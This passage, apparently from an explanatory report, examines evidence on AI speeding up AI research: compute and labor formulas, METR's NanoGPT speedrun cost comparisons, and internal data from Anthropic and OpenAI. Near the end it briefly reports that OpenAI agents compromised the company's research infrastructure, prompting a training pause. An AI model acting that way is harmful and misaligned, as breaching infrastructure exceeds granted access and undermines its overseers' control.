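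The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This could distort both results if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was constant at some other value. The problem is worse for the second version, which also holds training compute fixed. Research compute is then fixed too, so compute per employee can vary only with the number of employees. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job postings.

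Better evidence on how large a useful experiment has to be would settle the question. Gundlach's results favor the second version. The Muon optimizer is evidence against it, because it came out of a contest to train a very small model and developers have since used it in large ones such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Later work has mostly assumed how labor and compute contribute to progress instead of measuring it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research multiplies labor^0.55 by compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, time horizons that had been doubling every 3.5 months would double every 7. The model excludes runaway progress from software alone by assumption,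 so its forecast isn't evidence against that possibility.

### A contest with a public record

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, is a rare public record of research on training methods. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

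METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four relied on a deep idea, although METR thought a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. One agent found a setting that had had no effect for months without anyone noticing. Public sources don't show how much people guided these agents, or how many of their attempts failed.

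In July 2026 METR used the contest to compare the cost of human and AI research. It interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. From these, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human labor, or $2,500. That figure had stayed roughly steady while training time halved, so ideas weren't getting noticeably harder to find. METR then gave six AI models five days and up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026.

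METR calls the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve equal gains the agent's expenditure horizon. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 found a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

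| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Both companies have since released stronger models, so the best agents now probably have longer horizons than these.

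People and agents used compute very differently. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For the agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its setup, which gave them constant access to 32 chips. Still, the agents didn't save on experiments by thinking harder, as they would if labor could easily replace compute. Tests here took two minutes on eight chips, while a single test at a leading developer can cost millions of dollars, so neither result is much evidence about leading developers.

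### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers research at full scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks from August to October 2026 and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimates that Anthropic's ECI scores now rise 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

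Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the unreleased models, the scores would be consistent with a single jump in ability.

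METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74. With experiment compute fixed, producing that gain would take 6.7 times as much research labor under the harmonic-mean formula and 2.7 times as much under Greenblatt's. Both increases are conceivable, so the acceleration is not enough to determine which formula is right.

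However, experiment compute may not have stayed fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute. If labor and compute both double, Greenblatt's formula gives twice the progress, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labor and 45% from compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. This is compatible with METR's statement about training compute, since the extra chips could have gone to experiments. The two also partly disagree about whether to count AI's indirect effects. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too.

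Anthropic's own productivity figures are inconclusive. Its staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, which by Greenblatt's formula would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast at fixed compute. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the survey mostly captures "vibes" and doesn't clearly correspond to any particular kind of speed-up. Anthropic also reported an eightfold increase in merged code, but researchers write more code when it takes less effort, including code that adds little.

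Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If so, the supply of compute for experiments would not be close to limiting what research labor can achieve. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this could change soon.

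### Evidence from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, agents' total running time was lower than people's total working time. If a day of agent work equaled a day of human work, OpenAI's research labor would have quadrupled, but running time is a poor measure of labor. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

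OpenAI researchers were also each running more experiments, and the number per researcher in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's compute had also grown a lot over that period, so the count can't show how much of the rise came from agents. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks.

The company released success rates in November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

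This labor is no longer cheap. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, compared with just over $600 in mid-August, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its NanoGPT work, a person costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it can't run experiments on the chips its agents are using.

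### Whether people and institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

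The evidence from both companies is consistent with that gap. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks, and people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But a task that AI can't do limits research only in proportion to its share of the work. Nobody has measured what share of research tasks requires open-ended judgment. If it were a tenth and AI could do the rest, the earlier formula would still allow at least a tenfold increase in research capacity. If it were half, the limit could be as low as a doubling.

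The argument about institutions is stronger for AI's effects on society than for the speed of research. Hospitals and courts have to change their rules and retrain staff before they can make full use of a better model, while an AI company can give its researchers a new one the same day. So research can accelerate for some time before most people notice much difference.

Companies' own decisions can slow research too. In July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.
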